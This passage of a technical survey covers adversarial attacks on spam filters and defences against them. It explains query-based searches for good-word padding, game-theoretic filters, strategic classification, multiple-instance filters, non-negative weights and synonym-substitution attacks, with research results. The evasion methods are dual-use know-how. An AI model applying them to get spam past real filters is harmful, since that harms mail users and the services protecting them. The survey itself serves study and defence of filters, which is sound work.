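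To see why this works, suppose that the ideal advertisement scores G above the threshold and that the best disguise uses m changes. Those changes lower the score by at least G in total, so the strongest of them is worth at least G/m. Now suppose that the search has ended with more than 2m changes. None of them is unnecessary, so without the weakest one the others add up to less than G. There are at least 2m of these others, which means that the two weakest changes in the message are together worth less than G/m. The spammer could therefore have replaced both with the strongest change from the best disguise, and the search would not have ended. (The full proof also covers the case in which that change is already in the message.)

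In practice the search did better than its guarantee. Lowd and Meek ran a faster version 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using the same two types of filter trained on Hotmail mail. In more than half of the runs, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the smallest possible disguise, and it never needed more than 50% extra. With the full dictionary, the median disguise took 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. With only 1,000 random English words, it took 31 and 12, so a spammer doesn't need an especially good dictionary. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not start because swapping words in the body never changed the filter's classification.

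Disguising one message took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes with the full dictionary, or about 23,000 with the random words. Lowd and Meek called their algorithms practical on the poster for the paper, noting that a spammer can run queries in parallel. For bulk mail, however, a reusable list from First-N takes far fewer queries.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which either the blocked or the delivered region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Such classifiers include linear filters and detectors that flag anything outside a sphere around normal behaviour. The paper showed that an attacker can find close to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter without mapping the whole boundary. For linear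 classifiers, its method needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features. It assumes that the attacker can test any combination of feature values, which a spammer working with real words cannot always do.

### Defences that Lowd and Meek doubted

Graham-Cumming thought a mail system could easily defeat active attacks by giving spammers no feedback, which meant sending no bounce messages or error codes and not loading remote images. This works for a private mailbox, but on a public service spammers can see the results in their own accounts, as in the example Nelson and colleagues use.

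A service might still notice the testing, since Best-N involves tens of thousands of messages that differ by only a word or two. Neither group checked whether it would. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need to stay hidden, and that starting from the spam they want to send makes their purpose easier to guess. They set the problem aside because they were studying the best possible attack.

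Another possible defence is to look for the padding itself, since a list of unrelated words is easy to recognise. Lowd and Meek expected spammers to respond by hiding the words in plausible text. Spammers could search the web for paragraphs rich in good words, or have a language model write sentences around them. Ordinary prose would also lack the odd word sequences that may have helped CRM114 detect the padding. However, it would add some words with positive weights, so the message would probably need more padding. Lowd and Meek did not measure how much more.

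They also considered a filter that sometimes gives a wrong answer on purpose. If it errs at random with a fixed probability, the spammer can repeat each test and take the majority answer. With one wrong answer in ten, a majority of five tests is wrong less than 1% of the time. The filter could instead err more often near the threshold, where the attacks operate, but the spammer might then infer from the inconsistent answers that the threshold is close. In both cases the filter also misclassifies real mail. Lowd and Meek did not test these arguments experimentally, and *Adversarial Learning* lists the effect of noisy answers among its open questions.

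### Retraining on the padded spam

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. To test it, they used half of their 10,000 test messages to retrain the filters and the other half to test them again. They padded the spam in the retraining half with words from 1,000-word lists found with First-N or Best-N. The simulated spammer added random words from the list one at a time until the message got through. If the filter still blocked it after 100 words, the spammer sent the original.

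Lowd and Meek then added the padded messages, with their correct labels, to the 500,000 original ones and trained the filters again. Because 5,000 messages would make little difference among half a million, they tried including between one and 100 copies of each and chose the number that gave the best results. The table shows how the amount of blocked spam changed compared with the original filter when nobody was attacking it.

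| Filter and attack | Original filter, padded spam | Retrained filter, ordinary spam | Retrained filter, padded spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | −62.52% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | −87.22% | +1.38% | +1.38% |
| Maximum entropy, First-N | −99.76% | +0.60% | +0.30% |
| Maximum entropy, Best-N | −99.94% | +0.90% | −0.15% |

Before retraining, the attacks made the maximum entropy filter practically useless. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and usually slightly more. The retrained naive Bayes filter did equally well on padded and ordinary spam. This would be expected if the padding never got a message through, because the simulated spammer went back to the original text after 100 words had failed.

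The extra copies can turn a good word into a spam word. Suppose half the original training mail is spam, and a word occurs in 0.1% of ham and 0.02% of spam, which gives it a raw naive Bayes weight of −1.61. Suppose also that the retraining half contains 2,500 padded spam messages, each with 30 words from the list of 1,000, so the word appears in about 3% of them. If each message goes into the training data once, the weight rises only to −0.70 and the word still helps the spammer. With ten copies of each message, the weight rises to +1.07 and the word counts against the message.

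The same arithmetic suggests that the list's length matters. If the spammer drew 30 words from a list of 10,000, each word would appear in only 0.3% of the padded messages, and even ten copies would leave its weight at −0.79. But a longer list includes weaker words, so the spammer would have to add more of them to each message. Lowd and Meek chose 1,000 words to vary the attacks and did not report results for longer lists.

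A bigger limitation is that the retrained filters were tested on the same word lists again. The experiment shows that a filter can unlearn words spammers have already used against it, but not how it would do against a spammer who reruns First-N after the update and finds new words among the thousands left in the dictionary. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek ask whether what a spammer learns about a filter today will be useful tomorrow. Nelson and colleagues do not answer this either, since they assume that the filter stays fixed during the attack.

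Two other features of the test probably made retraining look slightly more effective than it was. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies using results on test data, which tends to make those results better than they would be on new mail. The retraining messages also came from the same week as the final test messages, so some of the improvement on ordinary spam may have come from fresher mail. Lowd and Meek did not retrain a filter on unpadded messages for comparison. Neither feature could explain a recovery from losing 99% of blocked spam to losing almost none.

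Lowd and Meek call the study preliminary and say that the value of retraining depends on whether the filter or the spammer adapts faster. They "assume (and hope!)" that the filter does. In their experiment, all of the spam in the retraining half used the padding attack. A campaign that made up 1% of Hotmail's mail would have given the Feedback Loop only a few hundred labelled examples a day, going by the volume that Hulten and colleagues report. Finding a new list with First-N takes three or four thousand test messages, which a spammer can send in parallel. Retraining could therefore catch up quickly with a trick that many spammers share, but a smaller campaign might end before the filter had seen enough of it.

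## Spam filtering as a game between spammer and filter

Retraining helps only after padded spam has arrived and users have labelled it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to anticipate the spammer's changes instead. They calculated how a spammer would disguise each message to get past a given filter, then built a second filter that recognises those disguises.

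They argued that existing methods for concept drift could not solve the problem, because those methods let the data change over time but do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier. The terms of a company's new project, for example, appear in its mail whatever weights the filter gives them, so a filter that keeps learning from recent mail will catch up. But spammers who pad their mail with "agenda" have a reason to switch to another word once the filter has learned that "agenda" now indicates spam, so each correction leads to another change.

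### What each player wants

Let x be a message as the spammer would most like to send it, A(x) the version the spammer actually sends, and C(A(x)) the filter's verdict. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues define, each player maximises an expected utility, summed over all messages x and their true classes y:

Spammer: Σ P(x, y) [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

Filter: Σ P(x, y) [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x) ]

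U_A and U_C are the values of a verdict to the spammer and the filter. In the experiments, the spammer gets 20 for each spam message delivered and nothing otherwise. The filter gets 1 for a correct verdict, loses 1 for missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. Only the spammer changes messages, and W is the total cost of those changes, with a separate cost for each changed feature. W can represent lost sales, since an advertisement full of unrelated words persuades fewer people. V is the cost of measuring the features, which is practically zero for email.

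Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Dalvi's group proved that one exists if every possible change either costs one unit or is ruled out, but finding an equilibrium is generally intractable. This approach also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly. The group therefore had the players take turns. The filter starts as ordinary naive Bayes, the spammer makes the best reply to it, and the filter then makes the best reply to the spammer.

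### The cheapest disguise

The spammer first computes the gap, which is the message's score minus the threshold. If the gap is negative, the message will get through unchanged. Otherwise the spammer calculates how much each possible change would lower the score, called its gain, and finds the set of changes with the lowest total cost whose gains add up to at least the gap. The spammer makes these changes only if they cost less than the value gained by having the message delivered instead of blocked.

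With the earlier example filter and a threshold of zero, an advertisement containing only "pills" scores 3.69, so the gap is 3.69. Suppose the spammer can add any of three words. "Thanks" fits easily into an advertisement and has a penalty of 1, but it lowers the score by only 1.20. "Agenda" has a penalty of 3 and "minutes" has a penalty of 4, and each lowers the score by 2.30.

| Words added | Gain | Cost | Delivered |
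|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 1.20 | 1 | no |
| agenda | 2.30 | 3 | no |
| minutes | 2.30 | 4 | no |
| thanks, agenda | 3.50 | 4 | no |
| thanks, minutes | 3.50 | 5 | no |
| agenda, minutes | 4.60 | 7 | yes |
| all three | 5.80 | 8 | yes |

The best disguise adds "agenda" and "minutes" at a cost of 7. If delivery is worth 20, the spammer uses it. If delivery is worth only 5, the spammer sends the original advertisement and the filter blocks it.

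"Thanks" offers the most gain for its cost, but the lowest-cost set leaves it out, so a spammer can't find that set by simply adding words in order of gain per unit of cost. The general problem is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem of choosing items by weight and value. If the spammer rounds the gains to whole steps, however, a computer can solve it quickly by first finding the lowest-cost way to close each smaller gap. When all words cost the same, the spammer only has to add the good words with the largest weights first.

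A cautious filter is easier to fool. With the other utilities as above, if blocking a legitimate message has a utility of −10, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. The log-odds threshold is then 1.70 and the gap shrinks to 1.99, which the spammer can close by adding only "agenda", at a cost of 3.

### Looking for disguised spam

When a message x′ arrives, the second filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into x′:

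P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. When the filter applies Bayes' rule, it replaces the ordinary frequency of x′ in spam with this sum and does not change the frequency for ham.

Suppose the message contains "pills", "agenda" and "minutes", and delivery is worth 20. Every spammer whose advertisement mentions "pills" will have included the other two words, so the filter calculates the same odds of 4,000 to 1 worked out earlier for that case. Ordinary retraining would eventually produce the same odds, but this filter can calculate them without having seen any padded examples.

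Checking every possible original would take far too long with a realistic vocabulary. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the minimum-cost disguise for some message, it is also the minimum-cost disguise for any version partway between the two. The filter can therefore start by undoing one change at a time. Removing "minutes" leaves a message with "pills" and "agenda", and the spammer would have disguised that message by adding "minutes". Removing "agenda" gives a similar result. Counting only these two originals, plus spam that had all three words from the start, gives odds of about 80 to 1. Such a lower bound was good enough in the experiments.

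The formula treats an unpadded message containing "pills" as legitimate, on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised it. This can let through legitimate mail about pills that the first filter would have blocked, but it also lets through plain advertisements from careless spammers. The published results for the second filter cover only disguised spam, and the case of several spammers with different habits was left for later work.

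### Tests on two mail collections

The first collection, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The second, Email-Data, has 789 spam messages and 642 messages about conferences and jobs. Dalvi and colleagues split each collection into ten parts for cross-validation, testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

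They simulated three attacks. In the first, each added word reduced the spammer's payoff by 1, which limited the spammer to about 20 words. In the second, each added character reduced the payoff by 0.1, which allowed about 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and each replacement reduced the payoff by 1. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam got through when the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 or 1,000.

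| Attack | Naive Bayes, cost 10 | Second filter, cost 10 | Naive Bayes, cost 1,000 | Second filter, cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported | 165 | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Twenty words were enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek's best list needed more than twenty to get only half of the blocked Hotmail spam past the same type of filter. The simulated spammer had the advantage of knowing every weight. The mailing list probably helped too, since linguists' discussions contain many words that rarely appear in spam.

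The second filter undid almost all the damage from added words. It still missed about as much spam as naive Bayes had before the attack, because those messages needed no disguise, so there was none to detect. It recovered less against synonyms, but still cut missed messages by more than half at the lower cost.

Naive Bayes blocked one or two legitimate messages in each test, and the second filter blocked none except for one in a synonym test. These few messages strongly affect the utilities. With a penalty of 10 for each legitimate message blocked, the counts imply that added words reduced naive Bayes's average utility from 0.93 to 0.66 (the maximum is 1), while the second filter achieved 0.94. With a penalty of 1,000, the gap under the same attack was wider, with the second filter at 0.89 and naive Bayes at 0.32, but more than half of that difference came from a single legitimate message.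 On Email-Data, where most of the mail is spam, the attacks pushed naive Bayes's utility below zero.

The researchers also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data to imitate natural drift, in which vocabulary changes for reasons unrelated to the filter. Both performed only slightly worse than when trained on Email-Data itself.

The game with added words then continued for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and padded spam to beat that model, and the filter adapted to the new padding. The second type of filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its utility kept alternating between two values. Good words that the spammer used in one round became common in spam, so the spammer dropped them in the next, which made them rare in spam and therefore good again. Lowd and Meek's retraining test could not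 show such a cycle because its word lists were fixed.

### What each side has to know

All these results assume that the spammer knows the filter's weights and that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and the value of a delivered message. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess.

Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, arguing that a spammer has to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiments. Their search by test messages showed that a spammer can find a near-minimal disguise without knowing the weights, so the missing knowledge gives an ordinary filter little protection. The missing knowledge is a bigger problem for the second filter, which relies on predicting exactly which disguise the spammer will choose.

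Suppose the spammer in the example knows a fourth word, "seminar", which gains 2.30, like "minutes", but costs 5. Adding "minutes" and "seminar" to the pill advertisement costs 9 instead of 7, which is still well below 20. The second filter finds no original message for which this would be the cheapest disguise, because "agenda" always costs less to add than either word. It therefore uses the ordinary frequencies, which give odds of 2 to 5, and delivers the message.

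The spammer in the model never tries this, because the model assumes, even in the repeated game, that the spammer believes the filter is plain naive Bayes. A real spammer wouldn't need to foresee the counter-move, because picking words at random from a long list, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did, would often produce combinations that the filter had not predicted.

### Letting the filter move first

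Later models assume that the spammer sees the final filter and adapts to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing one. Papernot and colleagues consider it a natural model for attacks on classifiers, because a defence must account for the resources an attack would require.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, looked for the filter weights that work best after senders have made their best reply to them. They penalized senders for the squared distance between the old and new versions of a message. The best reply then moves every message in the same direction, against the filter's weights, by varying distances. This lets standard software find a good solution, though it may be only a local optimum, which no small adjustment improves. The derivation assumes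 that senders can give a message any combination of feature values, whereas a real message either contains a word or doesn't.

Brückner and Scheffer tested this on four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest and tested it on all later messages. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in five. The advantage was small on a collection that covered only about three months, and it shrank as the training set grew.

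However, the spam in the test came from archives, so these spammers could not adapt to the filters being tested. The experiment shows that preparing for an attack can help a filter stay accurate for longer, but not that such preparation works against a spammer who studies the finished filter.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied the alternative in which both sides move simultaneously. Playing a Nash equilibrium is safe for the filter only if there is a single equilibrium, the spammer also plays it and the spammer knows nothing about the filter. A spammer with a test account can learn about the filter, which violates the last condition. Still, in the 2011 experiments, a filter built this way did almost as well as the best Stackelberg filter, with 14 significant wins to the latter's 16.

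*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a guarantee for the player who moves first. That player, Jury, publishes a classifier f, and the other, Contestant, may then alter an input x before Jury classifies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant alters the input only if doing so costs less than 2. For example, suppose a school uses the number of books at home to predict success and wants children from homes with at least 50. If parents will buy up to 30 books to get a child in, the school should require 80.

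The guarantee covers costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable, meaning that the cost of a change depends only on a score for the old version and a score for the new one. Jury then needs only to set a threshold on the second score, and can find a good one from labelled examples. Let h(x) be the correct label of the original input and Δ(x) the version that Contestant submits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

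P( h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ) ≥ OPT − ε

OPT is the best accuracy that any published classifier could achieve after Contestant's reply. Unlike the PAC guarantee, the guarantee relative to OPT allows for drift that depends on the classifier, but OPT itself may be low. If spam differed from ham only in words that anyone could freely add or remove, no published filter could tell them apart for long.

The model also assumes that honest people will adapt to the classifier. A family with 60 books has to buy another 20, and a legitimate sender might have to reword a message to get it delivered. Most people who write ordinary email will not do this, so a filter that raised its threshold in this way would block some of their messages.

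Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Their cost function treated removing a link or phone number as hard for a spammer and adding words as easy. Even when they deliberately gave the method a somewhat wrong cost function, it beat a standard linear classifier once simulated spammers made modest changes. The method therefore tolerates some error in the cost function, at least when spammers behave as the model predicts.

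A fixed cost per added word, as in the 2004 experiments, isn't separable, because the cost of turning one message into another depends on which words they share. Any cost function over a finite set of messages can be expressed as the minimum of several separable ones, and the method extends to such minimums, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to OPT is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no algorithm can always find even a local optimum in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Both results concern the worst case, so a filter designer may still find good weights for real mail, but has no general guarantee of doing so efficiently.

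## Filters that limit what an added word can do

Dalvi and colleagues' second filter depended on predicting exactly which words a spammer would add. A filter needs no such prediction if no added word can lower a message's score by much. In the earlier example, "agenda" and "minutes" get an advertisement for pills delivered because the filter adds up all the weights, so good words can cancel a spam word. Designers have tried scoring the parts of a message separately, keeping the largest weights small, and using no negative weights.

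### Scoring the parts of a message separately

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a filter that splits each message into parts and classifies the message as spam if at least one part looks like spam. This method, multiple instance learning, comes from drug research. A molecule can take several shapes and counts as active if any of them binds to the target protein, but a test shows only whether the molecule as a whole is active. Similarly, each training message is labeled as a whole, with no indication of which part is the advertisement.

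Their filter uses a form of logistic regression. It estimates a probability pⱼ that part j is spam, using the same word weights for every part, and treats a message as legitimate only if all its parts are:

P(spam | message) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

Training looks for the weights that make the labels of whole messages most probable under this formula.

Suppose the filter puts "pills" in one part and "agenda" and "minutes" in another, and uses the weights from the earlier example. The odds of spam are 40 to 1 for the first part and 1 to 100 for the second, so the probabilities are 0.976 and 0.010. The probability for the message is 1 − 0.024 × 0.990, or 0.976. The single sum gave odds of 2 to 5, or a probability of 0.29. More good words can push the second part's probability towards zero, but the message's probability stays at 0.976.

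This works only if the filter separates the advertisement from the padding, and Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of doing so:

- Split-half cuts the message in the middle. It relies on spammers putting their padding in a block at the beginning or end, to keep the advertisement readable.
- Split-term ignores position and sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups, according to their frequencies in the training mail.
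- Split-projection represents the message as a list of numbers, one per word, and computes a typical spam message and a typical legitimate one in the same form. The two parts are the message's components in the direction of each.
- Split-subtraction subtracts the average spam message from the message to get one part and the average legitimate message to get the other.

They tested these filters on 36,674 messages from the 2006 spam collection of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search and filtering systems. They divided the mail by date into 11 sets, trained on each set and tested on the next. They compared the filters with naive Bayes, ordinary logistic regression and a support vector machine, a linear filter that is trained to separate spam from ham by the widest gap. Each filter used 500 words.

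The simulated spammer padded half of the test spam with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 words much more frequent in legitimate mail than in spam. The spammer did not know which words the filters used, and the filters used only about a tenth of the added words. In the table, AUC is the probability that a filter scores a random spam message higher than a random legitimate one.

| Filter | Spam blocked, no added words | Spam blocked, 500 added words | AUC, no added words | AUC, 500 added words |
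|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 0.966 | 0.762 |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% | 0.957 | 0.702 |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% | 0.962 | 0.681 |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 0.981 | 0.702 |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% | 0.979 | 0.664 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 0.976 | 0.611 |

Because only half of the spam contained padding, the 50.0% for naive Bayes suggests that nearly every padded message got through. Split-term lost very little and, unlike retraining, needed no padded spam in its training data. But it was the worst of the seven at ranking ordinary mail, and it beat logistic regression only when the spammer added about 40 words or more.

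Split-half held up until the spammer had added about 50 words. Beyond that, the padding was probably long enough to spill into the half with the advertisement. A spammer can also scatter the padding. *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters with Instance Differentiation*, by Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge, gives an example in which "low", "mortgage" and "rate" appear on successive lines with good words on either side, so that a reader can still pick out the offer. When Jorgensen and colleagues inserted three good words before and after every six words of the spam, split-half blocked only 50.6% of it.

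A filter can also keep padding out of the score by reading only the start of each message. Jorgensen and colleagues also attacked a filter that checks whether a message compresses better with a model of spam or a model of legitimate mail. By default, it read only the first 2,500 bytes, which cut off some of the words added at the end. With 500 added words, it blocked 70.2% of spam when it read 5,000 bytes and 62.7% when it read 10,000. A spammer could presumably get around this limit by putting the padding first.

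Split-term assumes that legitimate mail contains no group of words that looks like spam on its own. If a pharmacist writes about "pills" in a message that also mentions an agenda and minutes, the ordinary filter delivers it because of the office words, but a filter that scores "pills" separately blocks it.

Jorgensen and colleagues set every filter's threshold so that one in ten blocked messages was legitimate. About two-thirds of the collection is spam, so at that setting split-term blocked roughly one in five legitimate messages when nobody was attacking. The ordinary filters blocked about as many, so the comparison is fair, but no mail service could use such a threshold. The AUC is a better guide to how much accuracy split-term loses. Given a random pair of one legitimate message and one spam message, split-term rated the legitimate one more likely to be spam 5.4% of the time, compared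 with 1.9% for logistic regression.

Good words help a filter classify ordinary mail. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the neutral and ham-like groups, padding no longer had any effect, but the filter never blocked more than 75.7% of spam. Ordinary logistic regression trained only on spam-like words gave a similar result, blocking at most 72.3%.

The most severe test padded every spam message with all the good words that the filter used. Split-term still blocked 74.3% of spam, and 77.2% of the messages it blocked were spam. Ordinary logistic regression blocked only 5.7% of spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

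### Spreading the weight over many words

A filter with a single sum can also force spammers to use more padding by limiting the weight of each word. If no weight is larger than M in either direction, adding or removing one word changes the score by at most M. A spammer whose message scores G above the blocking threshold must therefore add or remove at least G/M words. In the pill example, G is 3.69 and the heaviest good word has a weight of −2.30, so a spammer who only adds words needs at least two.

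The filter can lower M without also lowering G only by relying on many words of similar weight, as Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filter did to some extent with a stronger prior.

*Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) proposes several ways to even out the weights. One is averaging, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) describe in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*. The designer trains many linear filters on the same mail, each with a different random selection of words, and averages their weights. Suppose "refill" usually accompanies "pills" but is a slightly weaker sign of spam. An ordinary filter might rely almost entirely on "pills", but filters trained without "pills" have to give "refill" a substantial weight. The average is a single linear filter, so classifying a message takes no longer.

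Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, explain when even weights are the best defence. For training messages xᵢ with labels yᵢ (+1 for spam and −1 for ham), the filter should minimise

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c · maxⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term penalizes any message that is not on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, which keeps the scores from shrinking along with the weights. The second penalizes only the largest weight. Under mild conditions, minimizing this expression is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible changes to the training messages whose total across all words is at most c. This limit fits a spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible. An ordinary support vector machine penalizes the overall length of the weight vector, which works better against an attacker who changes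 every feature slightly, for instance by blurring an image.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam from TREC's 2007 collection, using the presence or absence of 200 words. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add or remove words. Of the five types of support vector machine they compared, the one that penalized the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changed words grew. Each of the five runs used only 500 training messages.

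They measured how even a filter's weights were by dividing the average absolute weight by the largest, which gives 1 if all words have the same absolute weight. When choosing each filter's settings for the spam test, they treated a gain of 0.1 in evenness as worth a loss of 0.02 in AUC.

A designer can sometimes make a filter more robust without losing accuracy. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) compared logistic regression with a support vector machine, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The eight filters were trained on the first 10,000 messages of the 2007 collection and tested on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer added good words and disguised spam words in order of absolute weight, up to a set limit.

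The evaluation plots accuracy against the number of words changed. Accuracy is the area under the curve of spam caught against legitimate mail blocked, counting only thresholds that block at most 10% of legitimate mail. With no words changed, the eight filters were about equally accurate, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to prefer one. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words was the most accurate at every limit on the number of words changed. The larger vocabulary may have helped because it let the filter spread its weight across more words, although it also gave the spammer more good words to choose from.

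Still, none of the eight filters caught any spam once the spammer could change enough words, between 30 and 50 depending on the filter. Evenly spread weights therefore force the spammer to change more words but don't prevent the attack. The defense also rests on the assumption that every word takes about the same effort to change. If spammers can paste in a hundred good words as easily as ten, having to change more words does little to stop them.

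In that comparison, all eight filters had similar accuracy on unaltered mail, so choosing the most robust one added almost no false positives. Biggio, Fumera and Roli warned in 2010 that evening out the weights may reduce accuracy in general, because it gives less weight to the most informative words. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) reports that Grosse and colleagues tried the same idea in malware detection, restricting a detector to features of nearly equal importance, and found it ineffective.

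### Doing without negative weights

Fleshman and colleagues trained filters in which no word can have a negative weight. The proof that padding cannot work against such a filter takes two lines:

s(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not.

Adding word j changes xⱼ from 0 to 1, so the score changes by wⱼ, which is never negative.

A blocked message therefore stays blocked no matter how many words the spammer adds or how well the spammer knows the filter. Training is also simple, because the program just sets any negative weight to zero after each adjustment. Good words end up with no weight, although legitimate mail still influences the threshold and the weights of spam words.

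To test this, Fleshman and colleagues trained logistic regression on the 2006 and 2007 TREC collections, using the 10,000 most common words in each. A spammer who knew the ordinary version's weights could get every spam message past the 2006 filter by adding the same seven words to each, and past the 2007 filter with four. Adding words did not get any spam past the non-negative version, but that version performed worse on ordinary mail, as the table shows.

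| Collection and filter | Accuracy | Share of spam blocked | Share of blocked mail that was spam | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 0.971 |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 0.835 |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.997 |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 0.930 |

If the test mail had the same proportion of spam as the full collections, these figures imply that false positives rose from about 5% to 15% of legitimate mail in 2006, and from about 0.2% to 7% in 2007. Fleshman and colleagues defend their method's loss of accuracy by pointing out that the added errors in their malware detectors were mainly missed malware, which is preferable in security products to blocking harmless files. That argument doesn't apply to their spam filters, which missed more spam and also blocked more legitimate mail.

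The method assumes that a filter can recognise spam from signs of spam alone. In the pill example, "agenda" and "minutes" would have a weight of zero, so every message whose only informative word is "pills" would get the same score. The filter would have to deliver all of these messages, including the advertisements, or block them all, including the legitimate ones.

Fleshman and colleagues call their 2006 result better than split-term's, but they compare it with Jorgensen and colleagues' most severe test. Against a spammer who did not know the filter's vocabulary, split-term blocked 92.7% of spam, and 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. The non-negative filter blocked 82.0% at a similar setting. This comparison is rough because the studies divided the mail differently and used vocabularies of different sizes, but it suggests that a complete guarantee against padding gives up more spam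 detection than most spammers' knowledge of the filter would justify.

The proof also requires that adding a word leaves the other features unchanged, which is not always true. Fleshman and colleagues applied their method to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program up to a fixed length and fills unused space with a special value. Appending harmless bytes got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the non-negative one, though the researchers had expected none to get past the latter. The network had learned to treat the filler as a slight sign of malware, and the added bytes replaced it. A spam filter that divided word counts by message length would have a similar weakness, because padding would lower the value for "pills".

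Fleshman and colleagues suggest running an ordinary filter alongside a non-negative one and switching to the non-negative filter during an attack. This would limit the extra false positives to periods of attack, provided the operator can tell when an attack is happening.

### Replacing the words that give spam away

All these designs rely on the words in the advertisement. A spammer who removes "pills" lowers the score even if no weight is negative, and leaves fewer words for split-term's spam-like group. Fleshman and colleagues limited their spam tests to added words, and Jorgensen and colleagues took no measures against disguised words.

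Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, wrote a program that replaces spam words with synonyms. They trained the learned component of SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages. For each word with a spam probability above a threshold of 60% or 80%, the program looked up alternatives in WordNet, using language software to guess the word's meaning from context. It then chose either the synonym with the lowest spam probability or a random one. In one version, if a word above 95% had no better synonym, the program disguised it by changing a letter, such as "i" to "1".

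The test used 100 spam messages from May 2007, with all headers except the subject line removed and any existing disguises undone. The table shows how many each filter failed to recognise as spam.

| Words replaced | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Above 80%, lowest-scoring synonym | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Above 60%, lowest-scoring synonym | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Above 60%, random synonym | 32 | 54 | 21 |
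| Above 60%, lowest-scoring synonym, some letters changed | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The attack more than doubled the number of messages that got past DSPAM, a filter that relies mainly on word statistics. It had much less effect on SpamAssassin, which adds points from many tests and blocks a message at 5. Some messages received more than 10 points for containing a single blacklisted link, so their wording didn't matter. The attack worked much better against SpamAssassin's learned component, which gave its highest spam score to 30% of the original messages but only 2% after the attack had replaced words and changed letters.

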